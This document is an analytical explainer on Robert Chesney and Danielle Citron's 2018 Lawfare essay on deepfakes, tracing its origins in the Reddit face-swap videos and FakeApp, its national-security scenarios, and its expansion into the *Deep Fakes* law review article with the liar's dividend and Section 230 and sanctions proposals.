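# Chesney and Citron's 2018 Lawfare essay on deepfakes and national security

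## What prompted the essay in February 2018?

*Deepfakes: A Looming Crisis for National Security, Democracy and Privacy?* (2018) is a short essay by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Lawfare, a website on national security law, published it on 21 February 2018. The word "deepfake" now usually means video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In February 2018 the word was only a few months old and meant pornographic videos in which a famous woman's face covered the performer's. Chesney and Citron applied it to forged recordings of politicians, soldiers and diplomats. They feared that such forgeries could swing an election or start a riot, and that over time they would wear down public trust in evidence of any kind.

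Chesney worked on national security, a field that covers covert foreign forgery. He taught at the University of Texas School of Law and had founded Lawfare with Benjamin Wittes and Jack Goldsmith. The biography in a later printout of the essay lists his subjects as detention, targeting, prosecution, covert action and the state secrets privilege. Citron studied online abuse, a subject that covers face-swapped pornography. According to a 2019 interview in Intelligencer, New York magazine's news site, she began writing about privacy in 2006 and online harassment in 2007, and her argument that online mobs violate their victims' civil rights made little sense to many colleagues at first. Her book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* came out in 2014. Later in 2018 the two posted a draft of their law review article, *Deep Fakes*, which lists Chesney as holder of the James Baker Chair at Texas and Citron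 as the Morton and Sophia Macht Professor of Law at the University of Maryland.

### The Reddit videos and FakeApp

The word "deepfake" started as a username. Samantha Cole, a reporter for VICE's technology site Motherboard, recalled in *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) that a Reddit user joined "deep", from deep learning, to "fake" and began posting sex videos under that name towards the end of 2017. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, says a Reddit forum for such videos opened on 2 November 2017.

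The technique was face-swapping, which replaces one person's face in a video with another's using a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples. The user first collects many pictures of the performer's and the celebrity's faces to train the network. One half of the network, shared by both faces, learns to reduce any picture to a compact description of pose, expression and lighting. The other half has two versions, one for each person, and each version learns to rebuild that person's face from such a description. After training, the user feeds in a frame showing the performer but uses the celebrity's version to rebuild the face, which produces the celebrity's face with the performer's expression. Software pastes that face over the original and repeats the process for the next frame.

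The user "deepfakes" made his fake pornographic videos on a home computer. He used open-source software libraries and pictures from Google, stock photos and YouTube, according to Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018). Cole broke the story on 11 December 2017 in a report since reposted as *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*. Her main example was a video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot, which did not track properly but could have fooled a viewer who was not looking closely. The Lawfare essay quotes Cole's warning about "believable videos of people doing and saying things they never did".

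In January a second Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", released FakeApp, a desktop program that took users from collecting the pictures, through training, to the finished video. Cole dates the release to mid-January, and DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) dates it to early January. Users did not have to install the programming language Python or read any code, according to the forum's guide, quoted in Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018). Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* reported that they needed a suitable graphics card, one or two good videos of the faces, and 8 to 12 hours. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at Dartmouth College, told the magazine that "some guy in his mother's basement with a PC can create it". He thought the app's output was not bad, but he was more worried about where the technology was heading.

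Making a realistic deepfake still took some skill. Kevin Roose of The New York Times tried FakeApp shortly after the essay appeared, as Chesney and Citron recount in the published version of their law review article, *Deep Fakes* (2019). Using 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, he made a semi-realistic video. To make a realistic one, with his face on the television host Jimmy Kimmel, he needed help from someone with experience of blending faces and footage. But in January 2018 it had become possible to make deepfakes without programming, and that was the change that mattered for the essay. Chesney and Citron did not mention Reddit or FakeApp in it, but they predicted that "user-friendly software" for making persuasive deepfakes would spread rapidly around the world.

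Cole's second report came out on 24 January under the headline "We Are Truly Fucked: Everyone Is Making AI-Generated Fake Porn Now". The essay opens with the first four words of that headline. (The 2018 draft of the law review article wrongly dates the report to 28 January. Sophos News was already summarising it on the 26th, and the published article has the correct date.) Also on 24 January, Julian Sanchez, a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, tweeted that face-swapped pornography was creepy, but that his first thought was of "fake news" and how much worse it would get. Chesney and Citron quote the tweet straight after the Motherboard line and add only "Indeed."

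Many other people also extended the concern from pornography to politics that week. Cole's report mentioned faked political speeches, in a passage quoted in *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do* (2018), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter. One participant there linked to a Reddit request for a fake sex video of Chechnya's leader. Another Reddit user had already combined video of Hitler with video of Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri. Sophos News relayed the ethicist Deborah Johnson's comments to Motherboard, in which she called the technology destabilising because it undermined trust. By 30 January, Engadget was presenting artificially generated video as the next fake news threat.

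A Reddit user named Gravity_Horse defended the videos, arguing that deepfakes would make real revenge porn less harmful because victims could dismiss even a genuine recording as fake. Four weeks later, Chesney and Citron described the same mechanism as a danger to democracy, since people could also dismiss true recordings they disliked.

By then websites had begun removing the videos. At the end of January users noticed that their clips were vanishing from Gfycat, a service for hosting short looping videos, and the company confirmed to Gizmodo (*The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun*) that it was deleting them on purpose. Discord, Twitter and Pornhub also banned such videos. On 8 February, by DW's dating, Reddit closed the forum that had given deepfakes their name because it broke the site's policy against involuntary pornography. The essay came out thirteen days later.

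### The Russian indictment

On 16 February, five days before the essay appeared, a federal grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three Russian organisations for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating that interference, brought the case. The organisations included the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as Americans on social media, using invented identities and ordinary posts without deepfakes.

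Chesney and Citron mention Mueller's "recent indictment", so they wrote at least that passage in the last five days before publication. They suggest that American law might do little against a foreign forger, since nobody could be sure that charges would deter the Russians accused of interfering in the 2016 election. They also conclude from the election that some hostile intelligence agencies would make sophisticated efforts to exploit deepfakes. The election also helps to explain the speed of the reaction in January. "Fake news" had become a household phrase during and after the 2016 campaign, so people who saw the Reddit videos already had a familiar category for them.

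### Earlier warnings, and what the essay added

Greg Allen had raised the problem before the essay did. In July 2017, before the Reddit forum existed, he argued in Wired's *AI Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy* (2017) that the world in which "seeing is believing" was about to end. His examples of footage that viewers could still trust were a politician taking a bribe, a soldier committing a war crime and a celebrity in a sex tape. All three have counterparts in the essay, which begins with celebrity sex videos and goes on to bribed officials and soldiers murdering civilians. The overlap doesn't prove borrowing, since most people would think of these examples, but it shows how much of the argument was already in print.

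In the same month Allen and Taniel Chan published a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017). They wrote that forged audio and video were getting better and cheaper, and would in time "challenge the basis of trust across many institutions". In the last of their eleven recommendations, they asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency to explore technical countermeasures. Chesney and Citron cite the report on the danger that an adversary will mix forgeries with genuine leaked documents.

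Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published a closer rival to the essay, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, at almost the same time. It surveyed how criminals and governments might abuse AI. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups, and the work grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. OpenAI, which took part, announced the report in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), dated 20 February, a day before the essay. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge lists the report under 21 February, the same day as the essay. Neither the report nor the essay can have drawn on the published version of the other.

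Like Chesney and Citron, Brundage and colleagues foresaw fake footage of politicians saying appalling things, expected good forgeries to help people deny true allegations, and thought that authoritarian governments might gain from a public that no longer trusted what it saw. They discussed deepfakes by name, as an early sign that seeing something would no longer be a reason to believe it, and judged that the crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the tool's spread at least somewhat. They were a little calmer about the current situation than Chesney and Citron. They thought that recording and authentication still had an edge over forgery, whereas Chesney and Citron doubted that the defence was keeping pace.

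Chesney and Citron wrote in *Deep Fakes* that they were "by no means the first" to see that the technique would migrate beyond pornography. Their footnote names Cole's second report and Sanchez's tweet, along with a radio broadcast and a BuzzFeed video from April 2018, after the essay. It leaves out Allen and Chan as well as Brundage and colleagues, all of whom have a better claim than Sanchez to have set out the security problem.

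The essay broadened the meaning of "deepfakes". Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same weeks, still used the word for face-swapping, chiefly in adult videos. Chesney and Citron told their readers to get used to the term and defined it as the digital alteration of audio, pictures or footage to impersonate a person or fake their actions, with a realism that unaided observers increasingly cannot detect. This definition covers forged audio, as well as video without a swapped face, such as the University of Washington's *Synthesizing Obama* research, which altered Barack Obama's lip movements to fit other words. It does not mention machine learning, which comes up only in the paragraphs after it, and the clumsy Gadot video would hardly meet its standard of realism. The spelling was also unsettled. Citron's copy of the essay's opening, on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and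 Society, has "deep fake" in two words. Lawfare's text now uses one word, except for a single "deep fakes" near the end, which suggests that somebody changed the spelling later.

The essay also extended the legal question to harms to the public. In January, lawyers had mostly asked what a woman could do about a fake sex video of herself, and The Next Web reported in *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) that many laws might apply but none covered the case fully. Chesney and Citron asked what the law could do about public harms, and turned to Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Brundage and colleagues had called the platforms critical points of control. Chesney and Citron added that the companies best placed to limit the damage had little reason to fear a lawsuit, so the courts were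 unlikely to help much.

Chesney and Citron's strongest claim to originality is their warning about a remedy they distrusted. In the 2019 article they say that they "break new ground" by warning early that deepfakes create incentives for solutions that destroy privacy. They also claim the first comprehensive survey of harms and responses, but that describes the long article better than the short essay. The essay already contains the privacy warning. It predicts a market for "immutable authentication trails", tamper-proof records of a person's movements and communications that a company would compile and hold so that a paying customer could disprove forgeries. The technical countermeasures in Brundage and colleagues apply to the recording, through software that detects a forgery or a certificate that a video went out live. Nothing in their list of defences resembles an authentication trail,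 which tracks a person all day, including when they are with other people.

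## What does the essay argue?

Chesney and Citron divide their essay of roughly two thousand words into five numbered parts. They begin with harm to individuals, then cover national security and democracy, the people likely to make deepfakes, and the limits of technology and law as remedies. The last part, on authentication trails, is the longest.

Chesney and Citron are confident that deepfake tools will spread and harm private people, but more tentative about the national crisis, which they raise as a question in their title. They write that the means of making persuasive deepfakes "will diffuse rapidly and globally" and that cyberstalkers "are sure to" torment victims with fake sex videos. They write only that political forgeries "could" or "might" appear, and that the public "may" become more willing to reject true facts.

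Chesney and Citron begin with the success of online falsehood before deepfakes. They attribute it to the reach of social media, people's bias towards what they already believe, and online circles in which everyone hears the same views and grows more extreme. They ask readers to think of a deepfake as a destructive version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. A deepfake also imitates a person, but its maker wants to deceive. *‘Deep Fakes’ a Looming Crisis*, an Outside the Beltway post from the same month, quotes this passage with "deep fakes" as two words, so Lawfare almost certainly changed the spelling later.

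### Harm to individuals

Chesney and Citron cite the fake sex videos of Gal Gadot and Emma Watson, and stress that the women had not consented. They argue that such a video takes away a woman's control over how others see her, reduces her to a sexual object and leaves her ashamed. It can also ruin her career, a danger they consider greater for ordinary people than for celebrities.

Chesney and Citron expected other personal attacks to follow. A jealous rival could break up a couple with fake evidence of an affair, and an enemy could end someone's career with a fake racist comment. A blackmailer could demand money or confidential information from an innocent victim who expected to have trouble disproving the video.

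The essay argues that exposing a forgery might not repair the damage, because the scandal would spread quickly and the technical rebuttal would not. Chesney and Citron give no evidence for this in the essay. In *Deep Fakes* they cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false stories than accurate ones. That study came out in March 2018, too late for the essay, and it compares false stories with true ones, not with corrections. They also cite a more relevant study of Facebook users, which found that people who read fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it. More recently, Scientific American introduced an interview with Hany Farid with much the same warning, that the damage is done before the fake is disproved.

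### The nine scenarios

The second part begins with two hoaxes that did not depend on deepfakes. Trolls had tried to start a panic over invented environmental disasters, and hackers may have fuelled the 2017 crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar by planting false quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site. *Deep Fakes* identifies the trolls as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which invented a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, and reports that the false quotations praised Iran. Chesney and Citron ask readers to imagine such lies with realistic video and audio, and list nine "terrifying possibilities".

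Four of the essay's nine examples involve forgeries that would discredit politicians or officials. Forged videos might show them taking bribes, uttering racial epithets or committing adultery. Other videos might show them doing horrific things in places where they had never been, or meeting with spies or criminals. A forged audio clip might seem to reveal a candidate's criminal behaviour on the eve of an election.

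Three more of the essay's hypothetical fakes would stir up anger and perhaps violence. One shows soldiers murdering civilians in a war zone, another shows a white police officer shooting an unarmed black man while shouting racial epithets, and a third shows an Israeli official saying or doing something so inflammatory that people riot in neighbouring countries. One of the remaining two is false audio, timed to disrupt a diplomatic initiative, in which American officials privately "admit" to planning an outrage overseas. The other is a video of emergency officials announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles or a pandemic in New York.

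All nine scenarios are possible, but Chesney and Citron do not estimate how likely each is, or how many people would have to believe the forgery and for how long. They argue mostly by analogy with written falsehoods, reasoning that if a fake quotation can inflame a quarrel between states, a fake video of the same words should do more harm. That is plausible, but they cite no study comparing the two, and the same precedents could equally be evidence that text is enough to cause the harm. Early in 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile, which came close to the last scenario without any video.

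The scenarios also differ in how easily people could check them. According to *Deep Fakes*, the hoaxes about Louisiana and Atlanta had only a limited reach, since the trolls had no proof to offer and anyone could easily find out the truth. A deepfake would supply the missing evidence, but people in Louisiana could still look outside and check. Nobody can check a private conversation that way, so false audio of officials "admitting" a plot would probably survive longer than a false missile warning, though a false warning could cause panic within minutes.

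Chesney and Citron say that all nine of their examples of harmful deepfakes depend on good execution and timing. In *Deep Fakes* they use the term "decisional chokepoints" for short periods when people make irreversible decisions. An election is the obvious example, since a voter who learns on Wednesday that a recording released on Monday was fake cannot change Tuesday's vote.

### The slow loss of trust

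Besides the immediate damage from a single forgery, Chesney and Citron feared a gradual loss of the trust that democracy needs, for two reasons. Deepfakes would add an especially dangerous kind of falsehood to public debate. They might also make people more willing to reject uncomfortable facts. Bias already makes people resist such facts, and knowing that deepfakes were everywhere would give them "a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence".

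Chesney and Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" after this essay, for a broader version of this second reason. In the essay, they describe an audience that deceives itself, but they do not mention the politician who exploits that audience by calling a genuine recording fake.

The two reasons partly conflict. If people learn to distrust video, forgers will find it harder to fool them, and some of the nine scenarios become less frightening. Chesney and Citron do not discuss this, but their remarks on bias suggest an answer. People might believe forged videos that suit them and dismiss real ones that do not, which would make both problems worse. If people instead doubted everything equally, they would ignore more true evidence but fall for fewer forgeries.

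Chesney and Citron add an example from the Belfer Center's 2017 report, in which an adversary steals sensitive documents and leaks them with forged documents and forged recordings that seem to confirm the forgeries. The real documents make the forgeries more believable, and public trust may suffer even if the government's rebuttal is credible. A precise rebuttal would also be awkward, since the government would have to say which documents were real. According to *Deep Fakes*, Russia had already tried a version of this without deepfakes during the 2017 French presidential election, when it released files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign after altering some of them. The operation failed, partly because it was clumsy and left Macron's team time to expose it.

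Chesney and Citron also thought that news organisations might hesitate to report real and disturbing events in case the footage turned out to be fake, and that somebody might use a deepfake to trap them. In *Deep Fakes* they cite a precedent for such a trap from November 2017, when The Washington Post reported that a woman had approached it with a false story about the Senate candidate Roy Moore, apparently as part of an undercover sting.

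### Who would make the deepfakes?

Chesney and Citron first consider hostile intelligence agencies as likely users of deepfakes, and they assume that American agencies have noticed the possibilities too. But they see no reason to think that governments will be the only ones with the technology, or even the first to have it. They give the example of a tool from the University of Washington.

Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Synthesizing Obama*, trained a neural network on Barack Obama's weekly video addresses to predict the shape of his mouth from the sound of his voice. Given a recording of him speaking, their software generated a realistic mouth for each moment and fitted it to the position of his head in an existing video. They could take Obama's words on health care from a campaign event and make him appear to say them in the Oval Office, according to GeekWire's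 *UW lip-sync from audio* (2017).

The tool supports the claim that academics might develop the technology before governments do. It is weaker evidence that almost anyone would soon be able to forge a speech. The words in the demonstration were Obama's own, so a forger who wanted him to say something new would also have needed an impersonator or a synthetic voice. The team trained the network on 17 hours of footage and chose Obama because it needed hours of good public video, as NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Lip Sync from Audio Clips* explains. Presidents and candidates, the likely targets of a political forgery, appear in that much footage, but most private people in 2017 did not. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman expected video calls to provide it one day.

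Chesney and Citron support their claim that deepfake technology would spread by referring readers to *The Future of Violence*, by Gabriella Blum and Benjamin Wittes, who co-founded Lawfare with Chesney. The book's reasoning, which they summarise only in *Deep Fakes*, is that dangerous technologies tend to spread unless they need a scarce ingredient that governments can control. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to obtain, but deepfakes mainly need knowledge, which academics and companies often have good reasons to publish. The spread of deepfakes is the best-supported prediction in the essay, and FakeApp had already begun to confirm it.

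### Why detection and law fall short

Chesney and Citron write that, ideally, the big social media platforms would run software that flagged deepfakes quickly and reliably and kept up as forgers improved. Even that would leave some victims unprotected, because a forger could send a fake video of an affair straight to the victim's husband without needing a platform to promote it.

Chesney and Citron doubted that software that could reliably detect deepfakes was coming soon. They relied on Farid, a Dartmouth forensics specialist who had pioneered PhotoDNA, which blocks images of child sexual abuse. Farid said that it would take decades to develop forensic technology that could "conclusively tell a real from a fake", and that a determined forger would design fakes to defeat it.

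Farid's remark came from a Wired report on fake pornography, published a week before the essay. A footnote in *Deep Fakes* describes two detection tools that Gfycat had already built. One looked for frames in which the software had drawn the face imperfectly. The other covered the face and searched the internet for the same body and background to find the original video. Chesney and Citron leave both tools out of the essay. Farid was talking about conclusive proof, and a platform needs much less to decide which clips its staff should look at. He has remained pessimistic, though. Schaper reported in *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos* that by 2026 Farid was struggling to recognise some AI-generated material himself.

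Chesney and Citron conclude from Farid's warning that detection research needs more money, perhaps vastly more. This is the closest the essay comes to a policy proposal.

Chesney and Citron see a modest role for the law. Public officials can sue for defamation over falsehoods made knowingly or recklessly, and somebody who forges a video to ruin a politician plainly knows it is false. Prosecutors could also use various criminal laws. But Section 230 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, even though platforms could limit the damage most easily.

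Congress passed Section 230 to encourage websites to remove offensive material, by promising not to hold them liable if they removed too much or too little. Citron and Wittes (2017) argued in *The Internet Will Not Break* that lower courts had stretched this immunity beyond its wording and purpose, and that modest changes by judges or Congress could, without harming free speech, end it for sites that deliberately host illegal material. So Citron did not regard the immunity as a permanent obstacle, but in the essay she and Chesney only report it and do not ask for a change in the law.

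Chesney and Citron also don't discuss what platforms might do without the threat of a lawsuit. Reddit and other sites had just banned the face-swapped videos, even though Section 230 protected the sites from liability. *Deep Fakes* suggests that platforms' own rules may be the most important response. Including that point would have made the essay stronger.

Foreign forgers, like the Russians whom Mueller had indicted, would be hard for American courts to reach whatever happened to Section 230.

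### Authentication trails

In the last part of the essay, Chesney and Citron imagine a world in which anyone can make a deepfake, no software can reliably expose one, and the law can neither punish nor deter the people responsible. They think somebody would then make money selling alibis.

A company that protected customers against deepfakes would record some or all of their movements, electronic messages, face-to-face conversations and visible surroundings. It would need a reputation for complete records that nobody could alter, and probably agreements with the platforms so that it could debunk forgeries quickly. Suppose a video shows a senator taking cash in a hotel room last Tuesday evening. The company checks her records, finds that she was giving a speech in another city, and alerts the platforms before the video spreads widely. An undated clip of a racist remark would be harder to disprove.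 The company would need a record of everything she had said, so better protection would require more intrusive tracking.

The customers would be people who feared becoming targets, and employers, who might require employees to accept the tracking unless the law stopped them. The service would protect only its customers, so it could do little about some of the worst scenarios in the second part, such as forged footage of unidentified soldiers killing civilians or of a police officer who did not exist.

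Chesney and Citron think the tracking would do "profound" harm to society. They first fear an "unraveling of privacy", in which people would consent to give up their privacy whatever the law did to protect it. The phrase comes from the law professor Scott Peppet, whom they do not name in the text. Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) is about people who disclose information about themselves to get ahead. Those who don't disclose then look as if they have "something to hide", in the words of a review on Jotwell. If nine out of ten job applicants accept the tracking, an employer will wonder why the tenth refused. The tenth loses some privacy anyway, because the other nine record the people they meet.

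Peppet had also raised the idea of an alibi in *The Quantified Self* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), where he said that people who streamed their location to friends would find it easier to prove where they had been. He also asked whether some people might have to track themselves, for instance to show that they were good parents. Chesney and Citron's essay adds deepfakes as a reason to buy the service.

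Chesney and Citron next worry about the vendor's power. The vendor would hold a more detailed record of human behaviour than any before, and could exploit it for marketing or research unless it chose not to. They call such a collection a "database of ruin", a term they borrow from the law professor Paul Ohm.

The police would want the records too. Under the third-party doctrine, American investigators did not need a warrant for records that a person had given to someone else, such as a company. When the essay appeared, the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to this rule in Carpenter v. United States, a case about phone location data. Later in 2018 it ruled that the police needed a warrant for such data, and Chesney and Citron concluded in *Deep Fakes* that the same would probably apply to a database of people's lives. The ruling weakens one of their arguments but not the more important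 one, that the records would cause trouble even if the police needed warrants. Detectives investigating one offence would discover others, along with embarrassing facts they could use to pressure the suspect, and they would learn similar things about everyone the suspect had met.

Chesney and Citron accept that the service might do more good than harm, particularly if legislators regulated access to the data. They say they want only to identify a possibility, and they name no company that was planning to sell such a service.

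## How did the essay become a law review article and reach lawmakers?

Chesney and Citron turned the essay into a 68-page law review article within five months. SSRN, a website where academics share papers before publication, lists *Deep Fakes* as written on 14 July 2018 and posted on 21 July. The California Law Review published the final version in 2019, in volume 107, starting at page 1753. Congress began to act on deepfakes while the article was still a draft.

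The article's title changes the essay's "Crisis" to "Challenge", drops the question mark, and puts privacy first and national security last. This order fits the text better, since both versions discuss harm to individuals before harm to the country.

### What they kept

The list of scenarios grew from nine in the essay to ten in the draft of *Deep Fakes* and eleven in the published article. The draft added a forged video of a Muslim man at a local mosque celebrating the Islamic State, which could provoke distrust of his community or violence against it. The published article added campaign material falsely attributed to a candidate.

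The fake campaign material differs legally from most of the other examples because it deceives voters about who is speaking. Chesney and Citron cite the free speech scholar Helen Norton, who argues that laws against impersonating government officials raise few constitutional problems. They think a law against impersonating candidates might also survive a challenge, whereas courts have repeatedly struck down general bans on lying in elections.

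Chesney and Citron also toned down the list as they revised it. The essay's "terrifying possibilities" are just "possibilities" in the draft. Politicians do "horrific things" in the essay and the draft, but only "things" in the published article. The false audio of American officials is at first "exquisitely timed" to disrupt diplomacy, and just "timed" in the final version.

*Deep Fakes* repeats the essay's warning about authentication trails, with almost the same ending. In both, Chesney and Citron call for careful reflection "before either deep fakes or responsive services get too far ahead of us", with only the spelling of "deepfakes" differing. Those words end the essay, but in *Deep Fakes* they close a subsection on what the authors now also call "life logs", followed by a discussion of the platforms' own rules.

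The law review article includes a legal obstacle that the essay overlooked. Some states make it a crime to intercept a conversation without everyone's consent, so a company selling life logs might decide not to record sound. Its customers could then prove where they had been but not what they had said, and would have little defence against forged audio. Chesney and Citron compared tracking by employers with police body cameras.

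They also qualified their claim that this warning was new. In a footnote in *Deep Fakes*, they conceded that the idea of a life log as an alibi was "by no means new" and credited the legal scholar Anita Allen, who wrote about lifelogging and surveillance in 2008. Their narrower claim is that deepfakes would give people a strong new reason to buy such a service.

### What they added

The article opens with a forgery that had already circulated. Emma González survived the February 2018 high school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and became a prominent campaigner for gun control. *Teen Vogue* published a video of her tearing up a shooting target, and somebody altered a still from it to show her tearing up the US Constitution. The fake spread widely and many people believed it. According to *Deep Fakes*, the damage was limited because the original was easy to find, journalists were paying attention,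 and the forgery was poor. A convincing deepfake of a private event would have no easily found original and no obvious flaws, and if the victim were obscure, few journalists would look into it.

The article also explains why deepfakes might keep improving. Its main example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image meant to resemble a collection of real ones. The discriminator scores the result, and the generator adjusts itself to score better next time. After many rounds, the images can become very realistic. FakeApp did not need a GAN to swap faces, but GANs help explain Hany Farid's fear that forgers would design fakes to defeat detection. A forger could train a generator against the detection software. David Gunning, who managed a detection project at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA,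 said that in theory a GAN could learn to pass every known test, though nobody knew whether there was a limit.

The essay mentioned no good uses of the technology, but the article gives them their own section. A teacher could show historical figures speaking to the class, or change the dialogue in a war film so that a commander and her lawyer discuss the laws of war. Filmmakers had already brought back the dead actor Peter Cushing for a *Star Wars* film in 2016. People who had lost their speech to the nerve disease ALS could speak in a synthetic version of their own voice. These examples also support the article's later argument against a ban, since a ban would be easier to defend if deepfakes did only harm.

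The section on harm adds the idea of "decisional chokepoints", and its most concrete example is the American football league's 2016 draft, in which teams take turns to choose new players. Just before it began, somebody released a video of the prospect Laremy Tunsil smoking marijuana through a gas mask. Teams passed him over, and he may have lost as much as $16 million. The video was genuine, but a fake would have cost him just as much if he had exposed it a day later, because the teams would already have made their choices. Chesney and Citron apply the same reasoning to summits, where a forgery might inflame public opinion just long enough to prevent an agreement.

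### The liar's dividend

The article's best-known addition is the phrase "liar's dividend", for the advantage a liar gains when public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The introduction to the draft of *Deep Fakes* refers a little tentatively to "what might be understood as" a liar's dividend, and the draft explains the idea under the heading "Beware the Cry of Deep-Fake News". In the published version, the introduction refers to "what we call the 'liar's dividend'", and the phrase also comes first in the heading.

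Chesney and Citron describe two ways deepfakes could help a guilty person deny the truth. He could forge a recording that seems to contradict the accusation, but somebody may expose the forgery. Or he could call the real recording a deepfake. This takes almost no effort and no technical skill, but it works only if his audience knows that convincing forgeries exist.

This leads to a paradox that the essay doesn't mention. The dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A campaign that teaches people not to trust every video protects them from forgers, but it also gives politicians caught on camera a more plausible excuse. Articles like Chesney and Citron's, which they hoped would alert the public, have the same two effects.

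Their evidence is too weak to support "in proportion". They cite no case of a politician escaping blame in this way and no experiment on whether the excuse works. They argue from the success of the phrase "fake news", which President Trump and others had used to dismiss unwelcome reporting, and from research showing that people tend to accept information that suits them. The paradox also depends on what people learn. People who know that videos can be faked have a reason to doubt all of them, but they can check the liar's excuse if they also know how to trace a clip to its source.

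Franklin Foer had already noticed the danger. In the May 2018 issue of *The Atlantic*, he predicted that a culprit caught on video would "simply declare the visual evidence a malicious concoction". *Deep Fakes* quotes the passage in a footnote. Chesney and Citron contributed the name for the danger and the point about education.

If a platform removes any video that users report as a deepfake, a wrongdoer can get rid of a genuine one by reporting it. Chesney and Citron therefore want platforms to tell users when they remove or hide a post as a suspected deepfake, and to give them a real chance to object. They would let software flag suspicious videos but normally leave the decision to people.

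### Why not ban deepfakes?

The essay proposed very little, but in the article Chesney and Citron survey remedies at length. They first reject a flat ban on deepfakes, because it would prohibit uses such as teaching history and restoring a person's lost voice along with faked videos of bribery. They also consider banning only deepfakes whose makers intend to deceive and cause serious harm, but they fear that officials would be quick to see bad intent in parodies of their own side.

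They doubted that a general ban would be constitutional in any case. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who lied about receiving a military medal, the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The ruling still left room for narrower laws against harmful lies such as fraud and defamation of private people.

Victims could already sue the maker of a deepfake for defamation and deliberate infliction of emotional distress, among other things. A victim who took the original photograph might also have a copyright claim. But victims would first have to identify the maker, who might be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay damages, and a lawsuit could draw more attention to the video. Because of these obstacles, Chesney and Citron turned back to the platforms.

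### A condition on Section 230

*Deep Fakes* illustrates the platforms' immunity with the case of Michael Herrick, who sued the dating app Grindr. Another user had impersonated him on the app, shared nude pictures of him, claimed he had rape fantasies, and given out his home address. More than a thousand men came to his home demanding sex. Grindr did not act on his many complaints, and the courts dismissed his case because of Section 230.

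Chesney and Citron propose making platforms earn this immunity. They take the idea from Citron's earlier article with Benjamin Wittes, and the draft of *Deep Fakes* quotes the wording. Section 230 says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. The amendment would limit this protection to a service that "takes reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its services". A platform that failed this test could no longer have a lawsuit dismissed by pointing to Section 230, but the victim would still have to prove defamation or some other wrong to win.

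What counts as reasonable would depend on the platform and the available technology. A social network with millions of daily posts could not answer every complaint within a day or two, but it might be able to block new copies of a video already found unlawful. Since software could not yet detect deepfakes reliably, the duty would require little detection at first. The duty would matter more in cases like Herrick's, where the victim had told the company exactly what was wrong.

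The main objection is that platforms would remove too much. A company that doesn't know what a jury will consider reasonable, and fears enormous damages, has good reason to delete anything doubtful. Some sites might close and others might never open. Chesney and Citron take this seriously and suggest four safeguards:

- The amendment would expire after a set period unless Congress renewed it, and in the meantime platforms would report what they removed and how far they relied on automatic filters.
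- The law would cap damages.
- A federal rule would deter frivolous lawsuits meant to silence lawful speech.
- Victims would have to notify the platform and give it time to respond before they could sue.

These safeguards address the concern about ruinous verdicts better than the concern about excessive removal. Section 230 would still protect platforms that remove too much, so a platform would take a legal risk by leaving a disputed video online but very little by deleting it. The notice requirement could make this worse, because a politician could send a notice about a genuine recording. The reports to Congress would show whether platforms were deleting too much, but only after they had done so. Chesney and Citron call the amendment only a partial solution.

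Chesney and Citron could cite FOSTA as a recent precedent for changing the law. The act, which Congress passed in 2018, allows some lawsuits against platforms that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Critics thought its vague language might make sites either censor more or stop moderating altogether. Chesney and Citron suggest that Congress may have done too little, since it added one exception and left the wider immunity in place.

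### Sanctions on foreign forgers

The article recommends economic sanctions against foreign forgers, whom American courts could hardly reach. A 1977 law lets the president impose sanctions quickly after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Barack Obama declared one in 2015 over hostile "cyber-enabled" activities, and after the 2016 election he expanded it to cover foreigners who tampered with information to interfere in elections.

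It was unclear whether Obama's order covered a foreign group that spread lies without hacking anything. In March 2018 the Trump administration suggested that it did by using it against Russia's Internet Research Agency. But the Treasury's explanation also mentioned stolen personal information, so the precedent was uncertain. Chesney and Citron recommended a new emergency declaration aimed at foreign attempts "to inject false information into America's political dialogue", whether or not hacking was involved.

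The recommendation covers much more than deepfakes, and it is in some tension with the argument against a ban. Chesney and Citron did not trust American officials to decide which political statements by Americans were false, but the recommendation would let officials decide this about statements by foreigners, a difference the two do not discuss.

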